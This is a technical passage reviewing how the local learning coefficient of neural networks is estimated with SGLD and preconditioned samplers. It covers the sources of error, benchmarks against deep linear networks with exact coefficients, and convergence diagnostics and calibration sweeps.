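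Researchers who track the LLC during training apply the estimator to checkpoints that are rarely minima. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that this works, since one would expect the chain to follow the gradient to lower loss. They still got stable estimates throughout training when the spring holding the chain near the checkpoint was strong enough. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which tracks the LLC of separate parts of a language model, relies more on the order of the estimates than on their values, partly because there is no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is a minimum.

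A short calculation removes some of the surprise. If the gradient at the starting point is g, the earliest change in the estimate becomes

λ̂(t) ≈ ½ nβεt · ( Σh − nβ‖g‖² )

The noise raises the loss through the curvature of every direction, while the downhill drift lowers it along only one. In a network with millions of weights, the curvature contributions can easily add up to more than the drift removes.

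The gradient term also carries an extra factor of nβ. Hoogland and colleagues sampled their language models at nβ = m/log m ≈ 22, with batches of m = 100. At that value, a gradient of norm 1 outweighs the curvature only if the Hessian trace is below 22. With the same gradient at nβ = 72,000, the trace would have to exceed 72,000 to keep the early estimate positive. The low values of nβ that researchers chose for numerical convenience probably account for much of the stability.

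Later in the run, the spring limits how far the estimate falls. If the loss falls linearly along the descent direction, the chain drifts until the spring balances the slope, which lowers the estimate by (nβ‖g‖)²/γ. With the Pythia settings, this reduction is only 0.33 for a gradient of norm 1, but 33 for a norm of 10.

This arithmetic explains why the estimates can be positive and stable, but not why they should reflect a network's internal structure. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the procedure gives the LLC of a different loss function, one for which the current weights are a critical point. Chen and Murfet suggest that their truncated data distribution could define that loss function.

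A more practical response is to keep the chain from moving along the gradient. In 2023, a group estimating LLCs for small networks trained on modular addition computed the gradient at the start of sampling and confined the chain to directions perpendicular to it, which made the starting point a critical point of the restricted loss. Removing one direction lowers the estimate by at most about ½ if that direction is quadratic. The group found the restricted estimates more robust but still described them as ad hoc, because they have no exact theoretical value and are more sensitive to the settings than estimates made at a minimum.

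The restriction guarantees a critical point, but not a minimum. The loss may still curve downwards in other directions, and the spring then holds the chain near w* only if γ is larger than nβ times the size of the negative curvature. If γ is smaller, the chain moves away from w* exponentially until it reaches a region where the loss curves upwards again.

### What limits a chain's reach

Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it explores in practice. They point out that a convergence proof for bounded spaces would not explain why their estimates work, because their Gaussian prior does not bound the space.

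In flat directions, free diffusion limits the variance of a weight to εt, and the spring limits it to about 1/γ. The smaller limit determines how far the chain can move.

| Run | Diffusion limit εt | Spring limit 1/γ | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, ε = 10⁻⁵ (Chen and Murfet) | 0.001 | 0.0033 | Chain length |
| Pythia-6.9B, ε = 10⁻⁴ (Chen and Murfet) | 0.01 | 0.0033 | Spring |
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.005 to 0.01 | Spring |
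| Toy model, highest-loss points (Chen and colleagues) | 0.005 | 10 | Chain length |
| Deep linear network at ε = 10⁻⁷ (Hitchcock and Hoogland) | 0.005 | 1 | Chain length |

In three of these five cases, the spring has little effect or only a secondary one, and the chain stays local mainly because the run ends. Changing γ slightly in such a run would barely change the estimate, so a user might wrongly conclude that the estimate does not depend on localisation.

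Stopping a chain early can give a better estimate of the local coefficient than letting it converge. Suppose the loss is a⁴b² and the chain starts at a = 1, b = 0. Near that point the loss grows as b² and is constant along a, so the local coefficient is 1/2. But the chain can move along b = 0 to a = 0, where the loss is just as low and the coefficient is only 1/4. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives the general rule that the coefficient of a region is the lowest one at any point in it, and the LLC is the limit as the region shrinks around w*.

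With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, the spring allows the chain to reach a = 0, and the exact posterior average is about 0.25. An SGLD chain with ε = 10⁻⁷ settles across the valley in about 70 steps. In 50,000 steps it moves only about 0.07 along the valley, so its estimate is 0.5, the correct local value. After several million steps, the estimate would begin to approach 0.25.

This works because the two movements have such different speeds. Chains of anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand steps give nearly the same estimate, and the region they explore is well defined. A real network may have directions that settle at every speed between these two. The chain's effective support would then keep growing as the chain gets longer, and the number of directions that contribute to the estimate might grow too.

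## Tests against networks whose true coefficient is known

The formulas for sampler error cover one direction at a time. Measuring the total error across a whole network requires a network whose λ is known exactly, and so far the only large ones are deep linear networks.

### Exact values for deep linear networks

A deep linear network with N layers can compute only what a single matrix can, but its minima are much more complicated. If the target function is a matrix B, every list of N matrices whose product is B has the lowest possible loss. These lists form flat sheets of several different dimensions that cross one another.

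In 2024 Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for λ at the most degenerate of these minima. When all layers have the same width d and B has rank r (the number of its independent rows), it simplifies to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by N. The first term counts the directions that would disturb the part of the network in use. The other two come from the d − r spare dimensions in each layer. For 20 layers of width 500 and a target of rank 250, the formula gives 110,157.5. A nondegenerate minimum with the same 5 million weights would have a coefficient of 2.5 million.

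*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) works out the dimensions of the sheets. A sheet's codimension is the number of weights minus its dimension. The paper's results imply that λ at any minimum is half the codimension of the largest sheet through it.

Take two layers of width 3 and a target of rank 1, which gives 18 weights:

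- If the first matrix is invertible, every nearby choice of it has exactly one partner that produces B. Nine directions are flat and the other nine raise the loss quadratically, so λ = 9/2.
- If both matrices have rank 2, the sheet has ten dimensions and λ = 8/2 = 4.
- If both matrices have rank 1, several sheets cross at that point. The largest still has ten dimensions, so λ is again 4, the value from Aoyagi's formula.

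In most models, half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. For instance, the minimum of w⁴ has codimension 1 but λ = 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular", and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating too freely from them. These networks are a good test of crossing valleys, but they do not include losses like w⁴.

### Early comparisons

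Lau and colleagues found that SGLD estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula across networks of about 1,000 to 100 million weights, even when ordinary training had first located the minimum. But the researchers drew their minima at random, and the formula gives only the lowest coefficient that any minimum of the network can have. In the 20-layer example, the local coefficient could be anywhere from 110,157.5 to 125,000 (half the number of entries in B). An estimate 10 per cent too low could therefore look almost exact when compared with the formula.

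Their training labels also contained no noise, so the minibatch gradient noise was zero at w* and small while the chain stayed nearby. These runs therefore provide little evidence about gradient noise, which can be the largest error at such a high nβ.

Furman and Lau (2024) also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. MALA removes minibatch error by using full gradients, and step-size error by accepting or rejecting each step. They used a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD batches of 32, and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones.

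This is good evidence that λ_stat was close to λ_post in that network. It has the same weakness as the deep linear tests, which also used noise-free labels. Both samplers also used a step size of 10⁻⁵, so if the chains were too short, both estimates could have been low by a similar amount.

### The Hitchcock and Hoogland benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the problem with the ground truth by constructing minima whose local coefficient they could calculate. They also added noise to the labels. The table lists their classes of network. Within each network, all layers have the same width.

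| Class | Layers | Width | Kind of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10K weights | 2–5 | 5–50 | Special and generic |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | Special |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Special |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Special |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Special |

Special minima are the most degenerate ones. To make one, Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a rank r between 0 and d/2 and have every layer pass on the same r coordinates and delete the rest. For a generic minimum, each layer passes on its own random set of coordinates, so the layers have different ranks and the point is usually less degenerate. In both cases they then apply a random change of basis between layers, which makes the weights more realistic without changing λ.

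Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient at special minima. At a generic minimum, a program has to find all the relevant sheets by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of problems grows so quickly with depth and width that Hitchcock and Hoogland could test generic minima only in small networks.

The tests ran one chain of 50,000 steps on each of 100 networks and averaged over the last 5,000 steps. Every sampler used the same nβ (about 72,000) and γ (1), so all of them were estimating the same exact posterior average. If two samplers consistently disagree on the same networks, the difference comes from the samplers and not from the scale being measured.

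Hitchcock and Hoogland's formula for the estimate takes its baseline from the first minibatch instead of the full dataset, which adds scatter to all the results. The error averages out over many networks, but it can shift any single estimate.

The tests covered five samplers. SGLD is the basic sampler. SGHMC gives the weights momentum and slows them with friction, and SGNHT does the same but adjusts the friction automatically when the weights move too fast or too slowly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are preconditioned samplers, which take their step-size rules from the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam.

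### How the preconditioners set their steps

At each step, RMSPropSGLD does the following for every weight i:

1. It computes the minibatch gradient g_i.
2. It updates a running average of the squared gradient, v_i ← b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i², where b is between 0 and 1 and v_i starts at 1.
3. It gives the weight its own step size, ε_i = ε/(√v_i + a), where the small constant a prevents division by zero.
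4. It makes an ordinary SGLD update with ε_i in place of ε, both in front of the gradient and in the noise variance.

AdamSGLD adds a running average of the gradient itself and uses that average in the update. It also corrects both averages for their starting values.

These rules shorten the steps of weights with large gradients. Suppose each weight has its own curvature h, and the variance of its per-example gradient is C = h, as in a well-fitted model. A typical minibatch gradient is then proportional to √h, so the step size ε_i is proportional to 1/√h. The product of step size and curvature, which governs both overshooting and the speed of settling, therefore grows as √h instead of h, and a 10,000-fold range of curvature produces only a 100-fold range in this product.

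The preconditioner works best when stiff and soft directions line up with individual weights. In the benchmark they don't, because the random change of basis mixes the weights within each layer. All the weights in a layer should then have gradients of similar size, so the preconditioner would give them similar steps. Its main benefit here may be to choose a suitable overall step size for each network and layer. That is still useful, since Lau and colleagues found that no single step size suited all the networks in a class.

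The nominal step sizes of different samplers are not comparable either. If a weight's typical minibatch gradient is 0.05, RMSPropSGLD soon takes steps about 20 times larger than plain SGLD would with the same ε.

### Accuracy at different step sizes

Hitchcock and Hoogland measure accuracy by the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. In the 10M class, every sampler had a mean error near zero at some step size. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did so over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and best combined low mean error with low spread.

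Plain SGLD's mean error was near zero at the same step sizes at which a significant fraction of runs diverged. This suggests that two opposite errors were cancelling, one from flat directions in which the sampler had not settled and one from stiff directions that it overcounted.

Suppose a network has 1,000 quadratic directions, so that the correct total is 500. If 900 of them have reached only 80 per cent of their final variance, they contribute 360 instead of 450. If the other 100 are stiff, with εκ = 2.57, they contribute 140 instead of 50. The estimate is then 500, which is correct even though the contribution from every direction is wrong. If the stiff directions of another network are 60 per cent stiffer, then with the same ε, εκ exceeds 4 and the chain diverges.

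Averaging over networks can hide errors in two more ways. Estimates that are too high for some networks offset those that are too low for others. The mean also excludes the runs that diverged, which probably had the highest curvature, so it covers an easier set of networks than the original hundred.

Two errors can cancel exactly at only one step size, because one grows and the other shrinks as the step size increases. A sampler that has settled and still has a small step-size error gives the same estimate over a range of step sizes. The wider accurate range of the preconditioned samplers is therefore better evidence of accuracy than a mean error of zero at a single step size.

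Their advantage also depends on network size. It was smaller in the 100M class than in the 10M class, and less clear in the 100K class. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in the small networks used for the generic minima.

RMSPropSGLD also makes it easier to notice when the step size is too large. Its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the number of weights, the highest value λ can take, and its loss traces show large spikes. With AdamSGLD, the estimates get worse gradually and the loss traces show no obvious sign of a problem.

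### Special and generic minima

The kind of minimum affected the samplers differently. For this comparison Hitchcock and Hoogland used the most accurate step size for each sampler.

| Sampler | Special minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, more scattered | Accurate |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Fairly accurate, more scattered | Fairly accurate, more precise |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Little or mild overestimation, more scattered | Consistently too high, but precise |

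The SGLD estimates may be low because the sampler settles slowly. In a network of three width-1 layers with all three weights at zero and a target of zero, the loss is (w₁w₂w₃)² and λ = 1/2. With ε = 10⁻⁷, each weight has a variance of about 0.005 after 50,000 steps, and the average loss is about 0.005³. An estimate from the last 5,000 steps is 0.008, compared with the true value of 1/2. In wider layers many such products add up, so the loss constrains the weights sooner and the shortfall is smaller, but the same mechanism applies. A generic minimum usually has fewer of these very flat directions.

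Hitchcock and Hoogland tried larger steps at special minima to let the weights travel further, but found little improvement and more numerical failures. This fits the explanation, because the stiff directions in the same network limit the step size to values too small for the flat directions to settle in the time available.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimation by the preconditioned samplers. One possible cause is a bias in the preconditioning itself. In *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025) showed that several published samplers with adaptive step sizes can be substantially biased, even with full-batch gradients and in the limit of vanishing steps. The samplers' inventors had offered theorems that these methods sample correctly. For most of the methods, a simple fix restores convergence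 to the right distribution but requires more computation.

A calculation with one weight shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the step size ε(w) depends on the current position and is otherwise tiny. If the update has no correction term for this dependence, the chain settles into a density proportional to

p(w)/ε(w)

where p(w) is the intended density. It spends too much time wherever its steps are short. RMSProp shortens steps where gradients are large, which usually means further from the minimum, so the average loss comes out too high. Making ε smaller doesn't help. The weight then barely moves while the running average forms, so the step size depends even more closely on the current position.

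In the extreme case of a quadratic loss with no gradient noise and negligible a, the step size is proportional to 1/|w|. This doubles the variance, so the direction contributes 1 to the estimate instead of 1/2. Gradient noise weakens this effect because it makes v_i nearly independent of position. At the benchmark's settings with C = h, the excess is under 1 per cent. The bias could therefore explain a clear overestimate only if the label noise were low or the gradients varied with position more than in this example.

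A constant preconditioner avoids the problem. Furman and Lau used one on networks whose adjacent layers they had rescaled in opposite directions, which leaves the function and λ unchanged. They set the step sizes by hand to match, which they could do only because they knew the rescaling factor, and the estimate stayed constant as that factor varied over eight orders of magnitude.

These results favour treating the differences between samplers as error. When two samplers use the same nβ and γ, a difference in scale cannot explain why one gives an estimate that is too low where the other is roughly right. The gap between their estimates also does not clearly identify the kind of minimum, because RMSPropSGLD tends to give a higher estimate than SGLD both at special minima, where SGLD is too low, and at generic minima, where RMSPropSGLD is too high.

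### When the order survives

Many users of LLC estimates rely mainly on how the estimates rank networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also report the order preservation rate, the share of network pairs that a sampler ranks correctly.

In the larger classes, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes. They ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates, so a chain can put networks in the right order while its estimates are still far too low.

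This was a fairly easy test because the true coefficients were often far apart. In the 10M class, they can range from 65,625 to 1,875,000 by Aoyagi's formula. A chain that has barely left w* measures total curvature, which, like the true coefficient, tends to be greater in larger networks. It could therefore rank many of these pairs correctly without measuring degeneracy. The coefficients of checkpoints from a single training run can be much closer together.

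The test of order also used only special minima, so it did not compare networks at special minima with networks at generic ones, where the samplers' biases are different. Suppose one network has a true coefficient of 100 at a special minimum, and another has 95 at a generic one. If SGLD's estimate is 10 per cent too low for the first and correct for the second, it returns 90 and 95, which puts the networks in the wrong order.

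These errors matter less within a single network. Special minima have the lowest coefficient of all the network's minima, so an estimate that is too low there, or too high at generic minima, exaggerates a real difference but doesn't reverse it. If training moved the network from one kind of minimum to the other, the estimate would change in the right direction but by too much.

### An attention head in a language model

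Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads, which they trained on text from the Pile. They estimated the coefficient of individual heads at checkpoints throughout training, letting only one head's weights vary at a time. The step sizes ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³.

For the head that Hitchcock and Hoogland plot, the second in the third layer, RMSPropSGLD produced similar curves over training at a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed and returned no number. They warn that SGLD can instead return plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of a problem.

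No one knows the true coefficient of an attention head, so comparing curves across step sizes tests consistency, not accuracy. Agreement makes a large step-size error less likely, but it does not rule out the kind of bias that Rensmeyer and Niggemann describe, because that bias remains as the steps shrink and could affect all the curves in a similar way.

### Exact values beyond deep linear networks

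Mathematicians have recently found exact coefficients for other models, including some with the higher-order flatness that deep linear networks lack. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* applies its algorithm to small polynomial networks. Every layer of these networks uses the same 2×2 matrix, which depends on two weights, and between layers the networks raise each unit's output to a power k. The table compares the exact coefficient at the point where both weights are zero with an SGLD estimate from five chains of 10,000 steps, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.

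| Power k | 1 layer: exact / SGLD | 2 layers: exact / SGLD | 3 layers: exact / SGLD | 4 layers: exact / SGLD | 5 layers: exact / SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 / 0.677 | 0.250 / 0.154 | 0.107 / 0.038 | 0.050 / 0.014 | 0.024 / 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.750 / 0.677 | 0.188 / 0.081 | 0.058 / 0.025 | 0.019 / 0.007 | – |
| 4 | 0.750 / 0.677 | 0.150 / 0.093 | 0.036 / 0.019 | – | – |

The SGLD estimate is too low in every case. For k = 2, its relative error grows from 9.7 per cent with one layer to 75.2 per cent with five. All the exact values fit the formula 3(k − 1)/(4(k^L − 1)), where L is the number of layers.

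The chains were probably too short for the deeper networks. With five layers and k = 2, the loss near zero behaves roughly like u⁶² + v¹²⁴, where u and v are combinations of the two weights. This loss is almost perfectly flat until the weights reach a size of about 1, but a freely diffusing weight typically travels only about 0.3 with these settings. The spring also restricts the weights to a distance of about 1, so it may lower even the exact posterior average. The paper used the same settings throughout, so its results show how SGLD performs without tuning rather than the best it can do.

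Even so, SGLD correctly orders 42 of the 45 pairs formed by the table's ten distinct exact values. All three mistakes involve networks with different powers k. With two layers, for example, SGLD gives a lower value for k = 3 than for k = 4, although the true coefficient is higher for k = 3. Some of the reversed estimates are very close together and could differ by chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if the error depended on the kind of degeneracy. Networks of the same kind would then have similar errors, and comparisons between them would be safer.

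Other exact values could extend these tests to networks with more weights. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies polynomial networks without the repeated matrix. Here d is the number of weights minus the number of independent ways to change them without changing the function (by rescaling units, for instance). If every other small change to the weights changes the function to first order, at every setting of the weights that computes it, λ = d/2. If only r of the d remaining directions change the function to first order, λ is at most (d + r)/4.

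Graziani's simplest example is a network that computes b·aᵏ·xᵏ with two weights, a and b. λ is 1/2 for any nonzero function but drops to 1/(2k) at a = b = 0. With k = 2, the loss is a⁴b² up to a constant, which was used earlier to show how a short chain can stay local. Raising k makes the minimum as degenerate as desired, so testing each sampler at increasing values of k could show how its error grows with degeneracy.

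So far, there are mostly only bounds on the coefficient for the activation functions of modern networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as swish. The calculation sets a limit that depends on the number of spare weights entering the hidden units, and the amounts counted against that limit come from the powers of x in the activation function's series.

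For a swish network with one input, three hidden units and one output that has learned the zero function, with all six weights at zero, Kurumadani's upper bound on λ is 1. This is half the number of terms in the sequence 1, 2, 4 and so on that can be added in order without exceeding 3. A nondegenerate minimum with six weights would have λ = 3. The bound matches earlier exact results for networks with one input but can be too high for networks with more inputs. An estimate well above the bound must be wrong, but one far below it could still be correct. The bound is therefore more useful for detecting the overestimates of preconditioned samplers than the low values that SGLD tends to give at degenerate minima.

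## Checks and calibration when the true value is unknown

For most networks no one knows λ, so researchers have to judge an estimate from the sampling run and from how the estimate changes with the sampler's settings. Each of the usual checks detects some of the biases described so far and misses others.

### Loss traces

The check that takes the least effort is to plot the recorded loss against the step number. The loss should rise from L(w*) and level off before the burn-in ends. If it is still climbing, the chain is too short. If it drops, the chain has probably reached a region of lower loss away from w*. Sudden spikes usually mean that the steps are too long for the stiffest directions.

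An estimate can still be biased when its trace is level, because gradient noise, the spring and moderate overshooting change the height at which the trace settles but not its shape. When εκ = 2, for example, the finite step doubles a direction's contribution to the estimate, but successive samples are independent, so the trace is flat almost from the first step.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measured drift in two ways. The Geweke test subtracts the average of the first tenth of the trace after burn-in from the average of the last half, then divides by the standard error of the difference. Values between −2 and 2 normally pass, but most of their chains were far outside this range. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to tightly clustered samples, which make even a tiny trend detectable. They set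 the test aside and instead divided the same difference by the overall average. The result was below 1 per cent for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 per cent for 22.

That substitution is reasonable, because the Geweke test measures whether a trend is detectable, not whether it is large. But a chain can show a small percentage difference and still be converging slowly. If the estimate grows with the logarithm of the chain length, a 1 per cent difference between those two stretches of a 4,000-step chain means the estimate rises by about 7 per cent for every tenfold increase in length. The percentage should also be calculated relative to the rise in loss above L(w*), because dividing by the total loss makes the drift look smaller than it is.

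### Agreement between chains

R-hat, or the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares several chains. With B as the variance of the chain averages and W as the average variance within a chain, it is roughly

R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

The Gelman–Rubin statistic is close to 1 when the chains agree, and Carroll and colleagues cite 1.1 or 1.2 as the usual limit. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision as the chain's correlated samples. Where the estimate has stopped changing with temperature, nβ times the loss has a variance of about λ, so the random error of the estimate is about √(λ/effective sample size). For λ = 100, an effective sample size of 25 gives an error of about 2.

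Both statistics measure scatter, so they can miss an error that all the chains share. Suppose eight chains start at w* and their values climb together at a steady rate from 0 to 1, reaching 1 as the run ends. The chains have the same average, so R-hat is about 1. Cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains raises R-hat to about 2, which is why the split version is the one to use.

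Minibatch noise in the recorded losses can also hide disagreement between chains. At Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings for deep linear networks, a standard deviation of 1 across the losses of individual examples gives this noise a standard deviation of about 3,200 in units of the LLC. Chain averages that differ by 300 would still give an R-hat of 1.004.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) shows that an estimate can pass convergence checks and still be far from the true value. Shirodkar and Narayanan required an R-hat of at most 1.10 and an effective sample size of at least 25 per chain, and also tried nine times the sampling budget. They calibrated the sampler on one three-layer linear network and reused the settings on others. The exact coefficient was 200 for nearly all of these networks, but the estimates ranged from 3.7 to 6.7. Estimates from five training runs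 of the same network typically agreed to within a few per cent.

The spring is a more likely cause of the gap than the one Shirodkar and Narayanan give, which is that the exact formula gives a global coefficient rather than a local one. The global coefficient is the lowest local coefficient at any minimum, so a local value cannot be below it. With γ = 300 and ε = 10⁻³, the spring makes even a flat direction settle in about three steps. The chains would converge almost at once to an average determined mostly by the spring, and running them nine times as long would not change the estimate. A strong spring therefore makes convergence checks easier to pass even though it makes the estimate less accurate.

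### Acceptance probability

The acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, Furman and Lau's reference sampler, can also serve as a diagnostic for SGLD. One can calculate it for each step of an SGLD chain without actually rejecting any. For a step from w to w′ it is the smaller of 1 and

exp(S(w) − S(w′)) · q(w|w′)/q(w′|w)

where S is the action and q(w′|w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. A low value means that the steps are too long for the tempered posterior.

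What counts as a low acceptance probability depends on the size of the network. For quadratic directions and small steps, the logarithm of the Metropolis acceptance ratio has a standard deviation of about ¼√(Σ(εκ)³), where the sum runs over all directions. A single direction with εκ = 1 gives an acceptance probability of about 90 per cent, and the finite step makes its contribution to the estimate 33 per cent too high. A million directions with εκ = 0.01 also give about 90 per cent, but the estimate is only 0.25 per cent too high. If εκ is 0.1 in all million directions, the Metropolis test would reject almost every step, although the estimate is only 2.5 per cent too high. A low acceptance probability may therefore be harmless in a large network.

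A good acceptance probability may mean little, because it approaches 1 as the steps shrink, even if the chain has barely left w*. It also doesn't show whether nβ and γ are suitable. Calculating it properly requires the loss and gradient on the full dataset at both ends of the step. Using one minibatch for all of these calculations takes less compute, but treats the minibatch as the whole dataset and so leaves out gradient noise.

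### The upper bound and numerical failure

The local learning coefficient is at most d/2, its value at a nondegenerate minimum, so an estimate above d/2 cannot be the true coefficient. Here d is the number of weights the sampler may change, so when sampling a single attention head, d counts only that head's weights.

The bound catches only gross errors in a large network. In the 20-layer linear network with a coefficient of 110,157.5, an estimate would have to be about 23 times too high to reach it. At low nβ, even a perfect sampler can give an estimate above the bound if the loss flattens far from the minimum. For L(w) = 1 − exp(−w²), the finite-scale coefficient at a tolerance of 0.9 is about 2, while the bound is ½. An estimate above the bound could therefore mean that nβ is too low rather than that the sampler has failed.

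Divergence is the easiest problem to notice, and Hitchcock and Hoogland count it as an advantage of RMSPropSGLD that its failures are obvious. But a run that finishes without overflowing may still have any of the other biases.

### The sweep by Carroll and colleagues

Since no single check covers everything, researchers usually calibrate by varying the settings. Carroll and colleagues studied transformers with 2.65 million weights that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. Some of these networks memorised a fixed set of regression tasks, while others learned a general method. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know which solution was more complex, and they chose their sampler settings as follows:

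1. They took a few training runs and checkpoints, and estimated the LLC over a grid of values of ε and nβ. Each chain had 500 burn-in steps followed by 1,000 recorded ones.
2. They plotted the estimate against ε for each nβ and looked for a range where it hardly changed. This plateau appears as an "elbow" in the curve, a criterion they take from a 2024 master's thesis by Xu.
3. Among the settings on a plateau, they preferred the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n.
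4. They then preferred the largest ε, so that chains could be shorter.

The final estimates used 8 chains of 4,000 steps each, and the first 2,500 steps of each chain were discarded. The sampler settings were nβ = 30, ε = 5×10⁻⁵, γ = 0.01 and a batch size of 1,024.

The error formulas give rough estimates for these settings. The finite step adds less than 1 per cent to a quadratic direction with a curvature below about 27. Gradient noise adds as much as 1 per cent only if the per-example gradient variance C is above 900. Both errors are therefore probably small in most directions.

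Soft directions are more doubtful. After 4,000 steps, a freely diffusing weight has a variance of 0.2, whereas the spring would allow 100. Chain length therefore limits how far the sampler moves in these directions, and γ has almost no effect. The relaxation times in the section on convergence imply that directions with a curvature below about 0.2 have not settled. The calibration chains ran for only 1,500 steps, so they left even more directions unsettled than the final chains did.

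The temperature is also far from the theoretical recommendation of nβ = n/log n. Each network trained on about 154 million sequences, so the recommended nβ is about 8 million, roughly 270,000 times the chosen value of 30.

### What a plateau shows

In a sweep with a fixed number of steps, a plateau means that over some range of ε, the chain has time to settle but does not yet overshoot. That range exists only if the number of steps is much larger than the ratio between the highest and lowest curvatures that matter. With 1,500 steps, there would be no true plateau if the curvatures were spread evenly over a thousandfold range.

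The curve may also be flat because the step size is too small. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that this keeps the estimate near zero, and a series of estimates close to zero looks flat on a linear scale.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* includes a sweep on the loss u²v², whose true coefficient is known to be 0.5. At the sweep's settings, nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, the exact posterior average is about 0.43. The table gives the estimates from the average loss, without measurement noise, and their standard deviation over five trials.

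| Step size ε | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁷ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The estimate rises steadily past the exact value without levelling off. Over the first three rows it changes by less than its scatter, so someone who saw only those rows could easily mistake them for a plateau. The paper chose ε = 10⁻⁵ because it gave the least scatter, and calls it an empirical operating point, not a universal optimum.

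Halving ε while doubling the number of steps would be more informative. A weight can still diffuse the same distance, so any change in the estimate comes mainly from the step size and the gradient noise. Increasing the number of steps at a fixed ε tests convergence separately.

A genuine plateau in ε shows that the sampler is close to the exact posterior average for the chosen nβ, but not that the temperature is right, because every nβ has its own average. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ with no spring, a good sampler would produce a plateau at 0.26 for nβ = 10 and another at 0.49 for nβ = 10⁶. Neither curve would give a reason to prefer one temperature over the other. The rule of taking the largest workable nβ settles the choice by what the sampler can handle, not by which scale is interesting.

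Estimates that barely change with γ also need careful interpretation. In the same paper, reducing γ from 1 to 0.0004 gave estimates between 0.387 and 0.397, while the exact average rises from 0.41 to 0.46. The estimates probably stay flat because a freely diffusing weight moves only about 1 during these runs, so reducing γ further has no effect. The paper cautions that this stable region does not prove that the answer is independent of γ.

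### Borrowing a known answer

Another approach is to choose the sampler's settings on a network whose coefficient is known. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, which studies how training examples affect one another. They measure this influence by the covariance between the losses on two examples as the sampler moves around w*, so they also need a good sampler.

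Their test case was a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units and eight training examples. They first estimated its LLC over a range of settings and compared the results with Aoyagi's exact formula. RMSPropSGLD did better than plain SGLD, and two constants in the preconditioner mattered little. The comparison also narrowed the range of γ. They then used these results to measure influence in the same network.

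Lee and colleagues used the known coefficient only to narrow the search for settings. They chose the final settings by how closely the measured influence of an example matched the effect of retraining without it. For a language model with 14 million weights, they chose the settings under which the tokens with the most influence on a given token best predicted its type.

The best settings for these targets can differ from the best settings for estimating the LLC. In the toy network, the closest match with retraining was at β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000. At those settings, a direction would need a curvature of 5 in the summed loss to contribute half of what it should to an LLC estimate.

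Reusing settings on a different network is riskier, because the same ε and nβ produce different errors when the curvatures differ. The quantities εnβh and γ/(nβh) should transfer better than the settings themselves, but computing them requires measuring the curvature of the new network. Deep linear networks also have no directions in which the loss near a minimum behaves like w⁴, so calibrating on them cannot test whether a chain is long enough for such directions.

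danmackinlay, in *lambda_hat*, provides software for testing samplers on small nonlinear networks instead. The reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another name for the hybrid Monte Carlo that Zambon and colleagues used. The project targets networks of up to about 100,000 weights and expects the reference method to become impractical as the network or dataset grows.

If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo converges, it gives the exact posterior average at the chosen nβ and γ. Comparing SGLD with it on a realistic network therefore measures SGLD's combined error from step size, minibatches and chain length, but not how far the exact average is from λ. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run needs its own convergence checks.

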